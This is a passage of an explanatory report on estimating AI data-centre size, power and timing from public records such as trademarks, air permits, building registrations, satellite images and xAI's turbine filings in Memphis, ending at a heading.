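OpenAI could apply so early because American law lets anyone who genuinely intends to use a name in business apply for it, even without a finished product. The USPTO examines the application and publishes the name so that others can object. If nobody does, the office issues a notice of allowance, and the applicant has six months to show that it is using the name. It can extend this deadline up to five times, to a maximum of three years.

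OpenAI's application for the GPT-5 trademark reached the objection stage on 24 September 2024, according to TrademarkDir's *GPT-5 Trademark*. If a notice of allowance had followed within a few months, OpenAI could have kept its claim until late 2027 without releasing anything called GPT-5. Gleanmark's *GPT-5 Trademark* still lists the application as pending, and its latest entry is from April 2026.

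The application contained little else of use. It covered software for "natural language processing" and generating speech and text, which would have described GPT-4 equally well. OpenAI's earlier trademarks don't offer a reliable interval either:

| Name | US application | Release | Timing of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22 December 2022 | 30 November 2022 | 22 days after release |
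| GPT-4 | 13 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 1 day before release |
| GPT-5 | 18 July 2023 | 7 August 2025 | 751 days before release |

The ChatGPT date comes from the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, which notes that OpenAI applied on the basis of intended use even though the chatbot was already available. OpenAI's later filing against another company's trademark shows that OpenAI first applied for the GPT-4 trademark abroad, on 1 February 2023. International rules let a company wait up to six months before filing in the United States and still keep the earlier date, so a company can secure a name before it appears in the American database. Someone watching only that database would have had one day's notice of GPT-4, and would have expected GPT-5 on 19 July 2023 if they had assumed the same gap between filing and release.

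## Counting US data centres from backup-generator permits

A company that applies for an air permit has normally chosen a site and engines, so the application is much better evidence of its plans than a trademark. In 2025 Business Insider used permits for backup generators to count US data centres. It found 1,240 built or approved by the end of 2024, up from 311 by 2010. It also estimated how much electricity the sites would use from the size of their generators.

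AHCJ, an association of health journalists, points out that no federal agency keeps a complete list of data centres, so the reporters had to build their own. Their list is probably the widest survey of American data centres made from a single type of public record. It is good evidence of where the sites are and who owns them, weaker evidence of how much power they use, and poor evidence of how many run AI.

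### From a permit to an owner

In PBS's *America's AI Data Center Boom* (2025), the reporter Hannah Beckler explains that her team asked all 50 states and the District of Columbia for backup-generator permits. Virginia publishes a list of 188, according to *American Data Centers* (2025), a programmer's blog post about Business Insider's dataset, but in some other states a web search won't find the permits. Asking regulators directly also had an advantage over waiting for public notices, because dozens of Texas data centres have obtained minor permits, which involve little or no notice, according to The Texas Tribune.

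After removing other kinds of facility, the reporters had to work out who owned each site, because many permits name only a shell company. The permit for a data centre in Mesa, Arizona, is in the name of Platypus Development LLC, which the reporters linked to Apple through a 2014 securities filing about a settlement with Apple. They also traced Nova Mango Farms LLC, the developer of a 254-acre site in Prince William County, Virginia, to its parent. Cleanview's tracker still lists Nova Mango Farms as the developer, without naming the parent.

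The dataset contains roughly 700 applicant names, which the reporters reduced to 305 owners. They used property records, utility filings, tax agreements, satellite images and local news to build and check the list, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The true cost of data centers*. Anyone can repeat much of this work for a single site. GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers* recommends looking up the applicant in OpenCorporates, a free company database, then searching land records for other plots registered to the same mailing address, since a shell company can have any name but needs a mailing address.

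Knowing who owns a data centre doesn't always tell you who uses it. Digital Realty and Equinix have the second and third most sites in the dataset, and both rent space to other companies. Their tenants don't need a permit for generators that belong to the landlord.

The figure of 1,240 counts sites, some of which have more than one building. Many records in the dataset stand for a single building, but others stand for a piece of land with several, and one Virginia permit covers six Amazon data centres. If a company adds five buildings under an existing permit, the number of sites may not change. On the other hand, data centres that closed before 2024 may be missing from the 2010 figure, which would make growth look faster than it was. The fourfold increase is therefore a rough guide to how quickly the industry spread, but weak evidence of how much computing it added.

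Estimates of location are more reliable. *Mapped* (Roeder, 2026) examined nearly 200 Virginia air permits and found that Loudoun County has almost half of the state's data-centre generators. The Washington Post put the state total at 10,500, so Loudoun has about 5,000.

### From generators to electricity

Operators rarely disclose how much electricity a data centre uses, so Business Insider estimated it in three steps:

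- Maximum use = generator capacity × 50% to 80%
- Average use = maximum use × 50%
- Yearly use = average use × 8,760 hours

The first step allows for spare generators. Some sites install a complete second set, which engineers call "2N", so they never need more than 50% of their generator capacity at once. Others install one more generator than they need, called "N+1". For these, Business Insider used a figure of 80%, or one spare for every four generators in use. The second step allows for data centres not always running at their maximum.

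A site with 100 generators of 3 megawatts each would have 300 megawatts of backup capacity. It would use 150 to 240 megawatts at its peak and 75 to 120 megawatts on average, or 0.66 to 1.05 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.

Apple's site in Mesa illustrates the method. The dataset lists its generators at a combined 249,715 horsepower, or about 186 megawatts. The estimated average use is 47 megawatts at 2N and 74 megawatts at N+1, or 0.41 to 0.65 TWh a year. The dataset also has columns for average use at 30%, 50% and 60% of generator capacity, so the reporters apparently tried other assumptions. At 60%, the site would use 112 megawatts, more than twice the lowest estimate.

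The Mesa record also includes a reporter's note listing 69 generators, whose ratings add up to about 357,000 horsepower, 43% more than the dataset's total for the site. The difference is unexplained, but the note may include engines that Apple replaced or never installed, or somebody may have made a mistake. Anyone relying on the figure for a single site should check the permit.

Business Insider estimated that US data centres would use 149.6 to 239.3 TWh of electricity a year if every permitted site came into use. Beckler compares the low end with Ohio's electricity use in 2023 and the high end with Florida's. Applying the formula in reverse to either figure gives about 68 gigawatts of generator capacity, or an average of 55 megawatts per site.

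Business Insider updated the estimate in 2026. According to AI Brief's *Permitted U.S. data centers could consume up to 358.8TWh a year* (2026), a short summary of the update, the reporters found 176 new permits in 34 states in 2025, the most of any year in the dataset. The national estimate rose to between 224.3 and 358.8 TWh a year. This implies about 102 gigawatts of generators, about 50% more than a year earlier.

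If all the extra capacity belonged to the 176 new permits, they would average about 194 megawatts each, three and a half times the earlier average. Some of the capacity may instead come from expansions at older sites, but a sharp increase in size fits other evidence. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) reports that only 10% of existing American data centres exceed 50 megawatts, while most of those in development exceed 100. This change in size is probably more useful for tracking AI than the number of sites.

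### Testing the assumptions

Amazon and Microsoft objected to Business Insider's estimates, and Amazon and the data-centre company QTS challenged the method again after the update. The companies know how much electricity they use, so their objections deserve some weight, but outsiders can't check them without the companies' usage figures.

A reporter in Oregon had a similar exchange with Amazon over a different calculation. *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes how she estimated the pollution from 14 Amazon data centres in a blackout. Amazon replied to an early version that its own numbers were much lower, but did not explain why. Ehrlich then found and corrected an error herself. When she sent the final version, Amazon no longer disputed the arithmetic, though it stressed that the generators normally run for only 12 hours a year.

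Business Insider's estimate depends on several assumptions, and they don't all err in the same direction.

The allowance for spare generators could be too generous. A large site with only one spare can use far more than 80% of its generator capacity. With 100 generators, it can use 99%. The error is much bigger if the generators can't power the whole site, as is sometimes the case at the largest AI data centres. If a site draws 300 megawatts at its peak but has generators for only 150, the formula would put its average use at 38 to 60 megawatts. If the site actually averaged half its peak, the true figure would be 150 megawatts, two and a half to four times the estimate.

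A US Department of Energy report from December 2024, quoted in Fierce Network's *Energy companies are struggling to keep up with data centers’ monster appetite*, also uses 50% average use for the industry as a whole. That may be too low for AI, because a company training a model wants to keep its expensive chips busy day and night, while an ordinary data centre has quiet hours when its customers are asleep. At 80%, the site with 100 generators would average 120 to 192 megawatts instead of 75 to 120.

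Counting every permitted site, by contrast, makes the estimate too high, because some will never open and others will open late. Even a finished building may use almost no electricity. GIJN describes a Bloomberg story about two completed data centres in Santa Clara, California, that stood empty because the city's utility could not supply them with power. The formula would treat both as if they were running normally. Business Insider said its total assumed that all the sites came online, but readers can easily mistake such a figure for current consumption.

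Permits also miss equipment that a company installs without one. Hale (2026) reports in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine* that in September 2026 the state fined the developer of a data centre in Vineland $1.1 million after a drone exposed 62 gas generators without permits. A survey of backup generators leaves out turbines at sites that generate their own power, unless the reporters request the turbine permits too.

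The Department of Energy estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, which falls inside Business Insider's original range. This only weakly supports the formula, because the official figure is also an estimate and covers a year in which some of the 1,240 sites did not yet exist. Unbuilt sites may have inflated Business Insider's total while undersized backup reduced it, and nobody knows whether the two errors are equally large. Even if they cancel out nationally, they don't at a single site. A researcher using the formula to estimate one large AI data centre's power, and from that its chips, would first need to check what the generators are meant to support.

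### Why most of the sites aren't AI data centres

The oldest permit in the dataset dates from 1976. The owners include Honda, Mastercard, Stanford University and the California legislature's lawyers, because their computers also need backup power.

Size is a better clue. The dataset labels 880 of the 1,240 sites, or 71%, as "not a hyperscaler", meaning that they are smaller than the huge data centres that cloud companies typically build. It labels 156 as possible hyperscalers. Most of the rest have several permits and no size label. The companies with the most sites are not always the ones with the most large sites:

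| Owner | All sites | Possible hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 177 | 45 |
| Digital Realty | 70 | 9 |
| Equinix | 53 | 1 |
| Google | 47 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 21 |
| QTS | 34 | 12 |
| Meta | 32 | 8 |

Even the 156 large sites are not necessarily for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also use such sites for storage, email, video and ordinary business software. Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects nearly half of American data-centre capacity in 2035 to serve AI. If that is right, more than half will still serve other purposes, even after an enormous AI building boom.

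Searching the dataset by AI company would not separate AI sites from the rest. The 156 possible hyperscalers belong to 25 organisations, which include the National Security Agency but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Sites that OpenAI and Anthropic rent may be listed under Amazon, Microsoft or a little-known landlord. The permits give researchers a list of places to check, but identifying the AI sites among them requires other evidence, such as a company announcement, a lease, or cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building.

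### What companies and utilities withheld

Business Insider found 19 permits in which the regulator had blacked out the generators' capacity, 12 of them Google's, though the published dataset marks 20 sites as redacted. Either count is less than 2% of all sites, but Google's 12 permits would be about a quarter of its 47 sites. The formula requires the capacity, so the national total presumably leaves these sites out. Google's count of 12 possible hyperscalers is also a minimum, because outsiders can't tell how large the redacted sites are.

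Regulators usually redact such figures because a company says they are trade secrets, and the same information can be secret for one company and public for its competitor. In Oregon, Google asked the state's environmental regulator to withhold the list of its diesel generators and their capacity, and the regulator agreed. Amazon left the same details public in its permits. Ehrlich could therefore list every generator at Amazon's 14 large data centres near the Columbia River, but not those at Google's data centres in The Dalles. She estimated that Amazon's generators would release about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour in a blackout, roughly twice as much as all the traffic in Oregon.

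Amazon's openness makes Google's claim look weak. If a list of generators gave competitors an important advantage, Amazon would have had good reason to hide its own. Google's claim could still be right, since its designs may differ more from the usual ones, but a regulator could reasonably have asked for evidence of harm before accepting it.

Companies and utilities have also fought over water records, which can be used to check permits because many data centres use water to carry away heat. Business Insider asked ten public utilities in Colorado for the total water use at certain business addresses. Eight supplied it, but Denver Water and Colorado Springs Utilities went to court, arguing that the figures were customers' "personal financial information" because anyone could multiply the water use by the published price to work out the bill.

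Both utilities lost on the same day. Roberts reports in *Judges in Denver and El Paso County order disclosure of data* that the judge in the Colorado Springs case held that the price of water is a cost, not personal financial information. The Denver judge found that the utility had shown no substantial injury to the public interest. Both judges ordered the utilities to pay Business Insider's legal fees, which should make other Colorado agencies more cautious about making the same argument. Trial court rulings don't bind other states, however, and the reporters' request for water figures for Apple's site in Arizona failed.

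The Western Virginia Water Authority blacked out the expected water use of a possible Google data centre in Botetourt County, Virginia, and the founder of a local news site sued. According to The Roanoke Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret*, a senior director at Google said the company wanted the figures kept secret because they "could be used to infer the size and design of the Project".

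A leaked draft agreement put water use at Google's planned data centre at 2 million gallons a day, possibly rising to 8 million. Evaporating 2 million gallons a day removes roughly 200 megawatts of heat, and almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. Some of the water would go down the drain, and some of the heat could escape without water, so the calculation gives only a rough estimate of the site's power. A competitor or researcher could still use it to tell whether Google was planning a medium-sized data centre or one of the largest in the country.

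The judge ruled for the journalist anyway. She held that Google could not call an estimate of how much water a public utility would supply proprietary, because Google did not own it. Google already publishes the yearly water use of its existing data centres, and the authority had promised to report actual use at Botetourt once the site became a customer. But the judge called information that arrives "when the ink is dry on the deal" useless to the public.

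The authority's lawyer then said it planned to appeal because Google still considered the figures proprietary. An appeal in Virginia can take a year, so a company can lose such a case and still keep the figures secret for much of the construction.

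## Estimating the computing power of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas

Outsiders can often use other evidence to estimate a figure that a company has had redacted. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, is a good test because there is so much evidence about it: air permits, building records, satellite and drone images, and statements by several companies. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built the site. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme that OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank announced in January 2025.

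Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the eight buildings' IT power at 824 megawatts and their computing power at 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI ranks Abilene second in the world among known AI data centres by computing power and third by IT power.

### From cooling fans to chips

Abilene was already on an older list of computing clusters when Epoch AI began its current database. Its researchers find other sites through news stories, company announcements and social media, and sometimes by accident. For example, while looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. They add a planned site only if construction has started and the developer seems likely to finish it.

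Next, the researchers study satellite images. A modern AI data centre usually has cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. A warehouse can be just as big, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that it will have only trucks and loading areas around it. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to follow construction. To count cooling fans, the researchers need images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, which they usually have to buy.

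At Abilene the images show rows of long boxes with 24 fans each, which the researchers recognised as air-cooled chillers. They estimate the capacity of such a unit with a statistical model that they built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Then they calculate:

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights, so cooling capacity falls between IT power and facility power. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.2, the Google building in Omaha, with 210.5 megawatts of cooling, must have between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power.

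If a company has disclosed how many chips it uses, the researchers can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can rarely use it, because few companies disclose the number of chips. Crusoe did so for Abilene. Direct reports of the site's power and the two models together gave six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147 as the most trustworthy. From there the calculation is the same as for a figure taken from a permit:

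- IT power = 147 / 1.4 = 105 megawatts. The higher default for peak PUE is plausible here, because air cooling in a hot climate tends to need more power.
- Number of chips = 105,000 kilowatts / (1.2 × 1.74) = about 50,300. Each of Nvidia's B200 chips draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts, and 1.74 is the usual allowance for other equipment.
- Computing power = 50,300 × 2.53 = about 127,000 H100-equivalents. A B200 has about 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that most frontier training runs probably use.

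Eight such buildings have about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The lowest of the six power estimates would give 48,000 chips per building and the highest 65,000. Using a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would raise the result by 17%, to about 59,000 chips per building.

Crusoe says in insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) that each building can operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". This can't be literally true. An NVL72 is a rack-sized server with 72 chips, so 50,000 of them would contain 3.6 million chips and need about 7.5 gigawatts, six times the power of the whole campus. If Crusoe meant 50,000 GB200s, which have two B200 chips each, the IT equipment alone would need 209 megawatts, more than the highest estimate for an entire building. Only a count of 50,000 individual chips is consistent with the building's power, and Epoch AI has found that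 companies usually mean this by such phrases.

The close match between 50,300 and 50,000 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the researchers already had Crusoe's figures when they chose 147 megawatts. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, had been handed over to the customer. That is 103 megawatts per building, exactly the IT power Crusoe had reported. But Oracle and Crusoe are partners and may both have been quoting the design figure. The chillers are the best independent evidence, because Crusoe had to install enough of them to keep the chips from overheating.

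### How large the errors can be

In the two cases where Epoch AI learned a site's true cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data. They expect 80% of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a building estimated at 103 megawatts, that means a range of 74 to 144 megawatts.

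The worst published mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed because this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a similar mistake that inflated an estimate by only half. The model also can't handle Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of AI chips.

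Images don't show what a building is for, either. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the researchers cut their estimate for Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, after an industry expert told them that several buildings they had counted didn't belong in the total.

Converting electrical power into computing power can add another error. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, 26% more than Abilene, but 20% less computing power, mainly because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. An analyst who thought the site used Nvidia chips like Abilene's would have estimated about 1.28 million H100-equivalents instead of 818,000.

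Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists replies in a study that images can still verify construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity. It found that company announcements did not always match images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so its defence of the method is not entirely independent. Abilene supports both views, since the chip count came from Crusoe and the images were most useful for following the construction.

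Even in Abilene, the images led the researchers to conclude too early that two of the buildings were running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which meant only two buildings, and the researchers halved their figure. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above in March. The only visible difference from Buildings 1 and 2 was that fewer cars were parked beside them.

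Forecasts were also too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Abilene would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026, but by the current timeline it did so around 1 November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so that date is a guess based on how long Building 3 took to go from a similar stage to operation.

All these figures describe a site's peak capacity. Epoch AI says AI data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, citing reporting by The Information, says Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of power and cooling problems. Counting chillers would not have revealed these outages.

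The accuracy figures apply only to sites that Epoch AI has found. Its database has grown from 13 American sites in November 2025 to 96 sites worldwide, but it could still be missing anywhere from about a fifth to 70% of the world's AI compute. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts or in other countries, where permit documents are often harder to get. Few of them are likely to be as well documented as Abilene.

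### What the air permits added

On 23 January 2025 Crusoe applied for a federal operating permit, which large polluters need in addition to permission to build. The file, in the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *TCEQ Notice* (2025), lists ten gas turbines (five Titan 350s of 38 megawatts each and five General Electric LM2500s of 34.1 megawatts each) and 18 Caterpillar diesel generators. The attached blueprints show a one-storey building of about 485,000 square feet with four wings, and name the architects and electrical contractor.

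The turbines' capacity supports the estimate of 147 megawatts per building. A diagram in the file shows them supplying "Data Center 1 & 2", and their combined capacity is 360 megawatts, or 180 per building. That is 23% more than the estimate, a plausible margin for a power plant that needs spare capacity.

Anyone who assumed that the diesel generators could power the whole site would have underestimated its computing power. The generators provide 43.5 megawatts, or about 22 per building, which converts to about 7,400 chips per building instead of 50,000. The shortfall was proportionally just as large after Crusoe added more generators. Hunterbrook Media's *Buried in Stargate's Permits* found 62 generators in the operating permit of January 2026, with a total capacity of about 170 megawatts, or 14% of the campus's facility power. Business Insider's formula would convert this to an average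 use of 43 to 68 megawatts. At 60% to 80% of capacity, the eight buildings would average 700 to 940 megawatts, at least ten times as much.

Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Hunterbrook Media that operators normally install enough backup power to run all their IT equipment. He suggested that Crusoe either could accept occasional outages or couldn't get enough generators. Some manufacturers had waiting times of up to 107 weeks.

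The permit also listed 34 of the generators as Caterpillar and 28 as Baudouin, a French engine brand with few American distributors. Hunterbrook Media argued that this was good news for Generac, the largest company selling Baudouin-powered generators in the United States. The argument warrants caution because an affiliated investment fund had bet on Generac's shares. The permit didn't name the company that would assemble the generators, and the reporters' phone calls suggested that a much smaller firm, IGSA Power, was supplying at least some of them.

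A permit doesn't show when equipment arrives. Drone images from 19 February 2026 showed that the area for the generators was still empty. The Texas Tribune later published a photograph of three generators and reported that Crusoe had built all 62. The newspaper says Crusoe received permission for all 62 in 2024, but the company's application from January 2025 lists only 18, so it probably added the rest later.

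A permit also doesn't show how much the equipment runs. Crusoe's application allowed for the turbines to run every hour of the year, but the company told reporters they were only for backup. Epoch AI describes the site's power as a mix of on-site gas and the grid, and thermal images from late March 2026 showed at least one turbine running. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* summarises a further application, in which the permit holder asked to run the five General Electric turbines on diesel for up to 200 hours a year each. This would make sense as a precaution against the gas supply failing.

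### Permission without public notice

Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the power plant, learned of the project only after construction began in the summer of 2024, when dust from the site reached her house. The law had not required anyone to tell her about the first air permits. Texas lets data centres install diesel generators under a "permit by rule" and gas turbines under a "standard permit". A chart in *Find, Track and Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Rose and Guerra, 2026) lists both as having no public notice.

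Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* identified at least 38 Texas data centres that had received such minor permits since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. More than half had estimated emissions just below the level that would have required public input and a closer review. One near San Antonio had estimated emissions of 99.8 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, when the threshold was 100. The Texas Tribune reports another at 249.1 tons, when the threshold was 250.

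These emissions estimates are poor evidence of a site's size, because they depend on running hours as well as equipment. Crusoe, for instance, limited some of its generators to 100 hours a year and others to 300. Two sites with almost identical emissions could therefore have very different amounts of equipment. The number and capacity of the generators are better evidence.

The year after getting its minor permits, Crusoe applied for a major one for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that Crusoe should have put everything in one application, and that splitting it could violate federal policy. The Texas regulator replied that it only issues permits that comply with the rules. The order of the applications mattered to the neighbours, because they could comment on the expansion but not on the original plant. Crusoe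 did have permits before it ran its turbines, unlike xAI in Memphis.

The minor permits were public despite the lack of notice. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, a post on the blog infrastructureresearch, describes a public list of Texas air permit registrations that the state updates every Friday. The blog used AI to search 340 entries for power generation and picked out three data-centre projects, including Abilene. It concludes that the permit "always" comes before the announcement, but it published this after Abilene was famous, when it was easy to see which company names mattered. A fair test would start with the list as it stood in 2024 and also count the false alarms.

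Someone who already knows about a site can ask the regulator for correspondence and technical documents about it. Rose and Guerra advise allowing ten business days for a reply, which is quick enough for a researcher following a two-year construction project. Such requests are no help to a neighbour who doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

### A year's notice of the opening date

The most useful records for timing came from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which registers large building projects to check that disabled people will be able to use them. The registration form has fields for the start date, completion date, cost and floor area.

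| Date | Event or record | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Crews begin clearing land | A large building site |
| 22 July 2024 | Crusoe's subsidiary registers Building 1 | Address, owner, floor area and a start date of 1 June |
| 4 September 2024 | It registers the interior of Building 1 | A data hall, due on 15 September 2025 |
| 16 December 2024 | It registers the interior of Building 2 | Four data halls, due on 24 December 2025 |
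| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate | The companies behind the programme |
| 23 January 2025 | Crusoe applies for the federal operating permit | Turbines, generators and blueprints |
| About 26 September 2025 | Building 1 is fully operational | |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle reports on progress | Six buildings in use, with 618 megawatts |
| About 1 November 2026 | The last two buildings probably start operating | |

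The first registration, in the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), came seven weeks after work had started, but six months before the Stargate announcement and 14 months before the first building opened. At some point Crusoe and Lancium, which owns the surrounding campus, also announced the project. Expansion Solutions' *Crusoe to Build Data Center Outside Abilene, Texas* reports that they expected it to have power in 2025.

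The completion dates in state records were surprisingly accurate. In September 2024 the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation recorded that the interior of Building 1 would be ready on 15 September 2025. A satellite image taken 11 days after that date showed a finished building, and four days later Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. Building 2 is a weaker test because Epoch AI took the building's opening date directly from the department, and the satellite images show only that crews finished it between late September and mid-January. Building 4 was due by late March 2026 but probably opened about two months late.

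These records gave observers about a year's notice, with errors ranging from days to a couple of months. They were less helpful for identifying who would use the building. The registrations call it "Project Ludicrous", while the air permits call the same site "Longhorn Data Center". An observer could connect the two because both named Abilene DC 1, LLC as the owner, and the air permit application identified this company as Crusoe. But the first registration listed no tenant, the next two gave only a person's name and a telephone number, and none mentioned OpenAI or Oracle.

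Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, then informed the regulator that the permit had passed to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association in June 2025. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's draft *Federal Operating Permit* uses that name and describes the business as "Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services". Someone who found the draft without the earlier file would have had more trouble tracing the site to Crusoe, let alone to OpenAI.

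The expansion shows why the tenant matters. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists Crusoe as the applicant for the major permit. OpenAI had planned to enlarge the site to 2.1 gigawatts, but it dropped the plan in March 2026, and Microsoft later agreed to take 900 megawatts next door. By then the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2025) had registered a ninth building of 738,000 square feet, with a completion date of April 2027. The record was a good early sign that the campus would grow, but adding the building to OpenAI's total would probably have credited OpenAI with computing power that is going to Microsoft.

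## xAI's data centres in Memphis, where the permits came after the turbines

Crusoe had permits for its turbines in Abilene before it ran them, but xAI ran gas turbines at two sites in and near Memphis, Tennessee, for months before it had an air permit for either site. Someone relying on permits would have found no sign of the turbines at first, and later would have greatly underestimated them.

Much of the public timeline comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The centre represents the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, in a lawsuit against xAI, so its account of the law is one side's argument. But state records and independent reporting support many of its dates and numbers.

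### Memphis: an application for 15 turbines, photographs of 35

On 5 June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in Memphis. xAI soon began installing gas turbines at the site, now called Colossus 1, and residents noticed them. On 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county health department, which issues air permits there, for any permits covering the site, and the department found none.

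In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs from 9 April showed 35, so an analyst relying on the application could easily have underestimated the size of the power plant. Days later the mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running. Running turbines are hot enough to show up on a thermal camera, and thermal images taken on 24 April showed more than 30 in operation. The images don't prove how many were running on the day the mayor spoke, but they make his figure hard to believe.

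Local officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could hardly check whether xAI kept to that limit, because without a filing they didn't know when each turbine had arrived. If the first turbines arrived soon after the announcement and stayed, the exemption for them expired around June 2025.

The NAACP gave formal notice on 17 June that it intended to sue. The county approved 15 turbines on 2 July, about a year after xAI installed the first ones, and xAI removed the rest. Local groups appealed against the county's decisions, but in December the air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, so it never ruled on whether the exemption was valid.

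### Southaven: from 18 turbines to 69

xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, gets power from turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), an xAI manager said in July 2025 that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. An affiliate called MZX Tech had registered in Mississippi in May. It bought a former power plant in Southaven in July, and the trade press reported the purchase within days. Anyone following these events had a hint of what was coming before the first turbines arrived on 1 August, but no idea how many to expect.

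On 25 July xAI emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to use temporary turbines before receiving an air permit, and the regulator agreed four days later. In August xAI's consultant wrote that 16 turbines were planned. The number was 18 by 10 September and 27 in December. Neither xAI nor the regulator had announced any of this, but the plaintiffs later obtained the emails through public records requests. Neighbours began complaining about the noise in November, which the Southern Environmental Law Center calls the first public sign of the turbines.

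The most complete record appeared a year after the first delivery. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, a settlement with MZX Tech dated 30 July 2026, lists the arrival date and capacity of 69 temporary turbines. It's therefore possible to count how many were on the site on any earlier day:

| Date | What the public knew | Turbines on site, from the state's list |
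|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | No official figure | 18 |
| Late January 2026 | xAI has acknowledged 27 | 27 |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sues over at least 27 | 37 |
| 14 July 2026 | Reuters reports 59 | 67 |
| 30 July 2026 | The state's order lists 69 | 69 |

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that Reuters took its figure from correspondence between regulators and xAI's representatives. The emails were probably about a month old, since the state's list has 60 turbines in mid-June. Although the reporting was good and based on official documents, its count was eight turbines behind when it was published.

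The error is larger in megawatts, because most of the later turbines were bigger. The first 27 had a combined rated capacity of 576 megawatts, and all 69 together had 1,776 megawatts. An analyst who relied on xAI's January count in July would have underestimated the capacity by two thirds. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, gives almost the same total capacity and compares it to the state's largest power plants.

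The state's list allows a rare check of turbine counts made from the air. An aerial photograph from 31 October 2025 showed 18 turbines and a satellite image from 9 February 2026 showed 27, and both counts match the list exactly. This was not a blind test, because the plaintiffs already had the consultant's emails when they published the counts. Turbines on open ground are also much easier to count than chips inside a building.

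Capacity doesn't show how much electricity the data centre uses. Thermal images from 31 October showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. In late January the news organisation Floodlight flew its own thermal drone over the site and found 15 of 27 running (*'A different set of rules'*). Applying that share to July's capacity gives roughly 1 gigawatt in use, but this is only a guess, because the turbines differ in size and xAI may have run the later ones harder.

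The records can also be used to check the company's claims. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk, xAI's founder, posted that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. According to the state's list, the 27 turbines then on site had an expected output of about 505 megawatts. Either the data centre was getting a similar amount from elsewhere, such as the grid, or it was not yet drawing a gigawatt.

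### A permit for a different power plant

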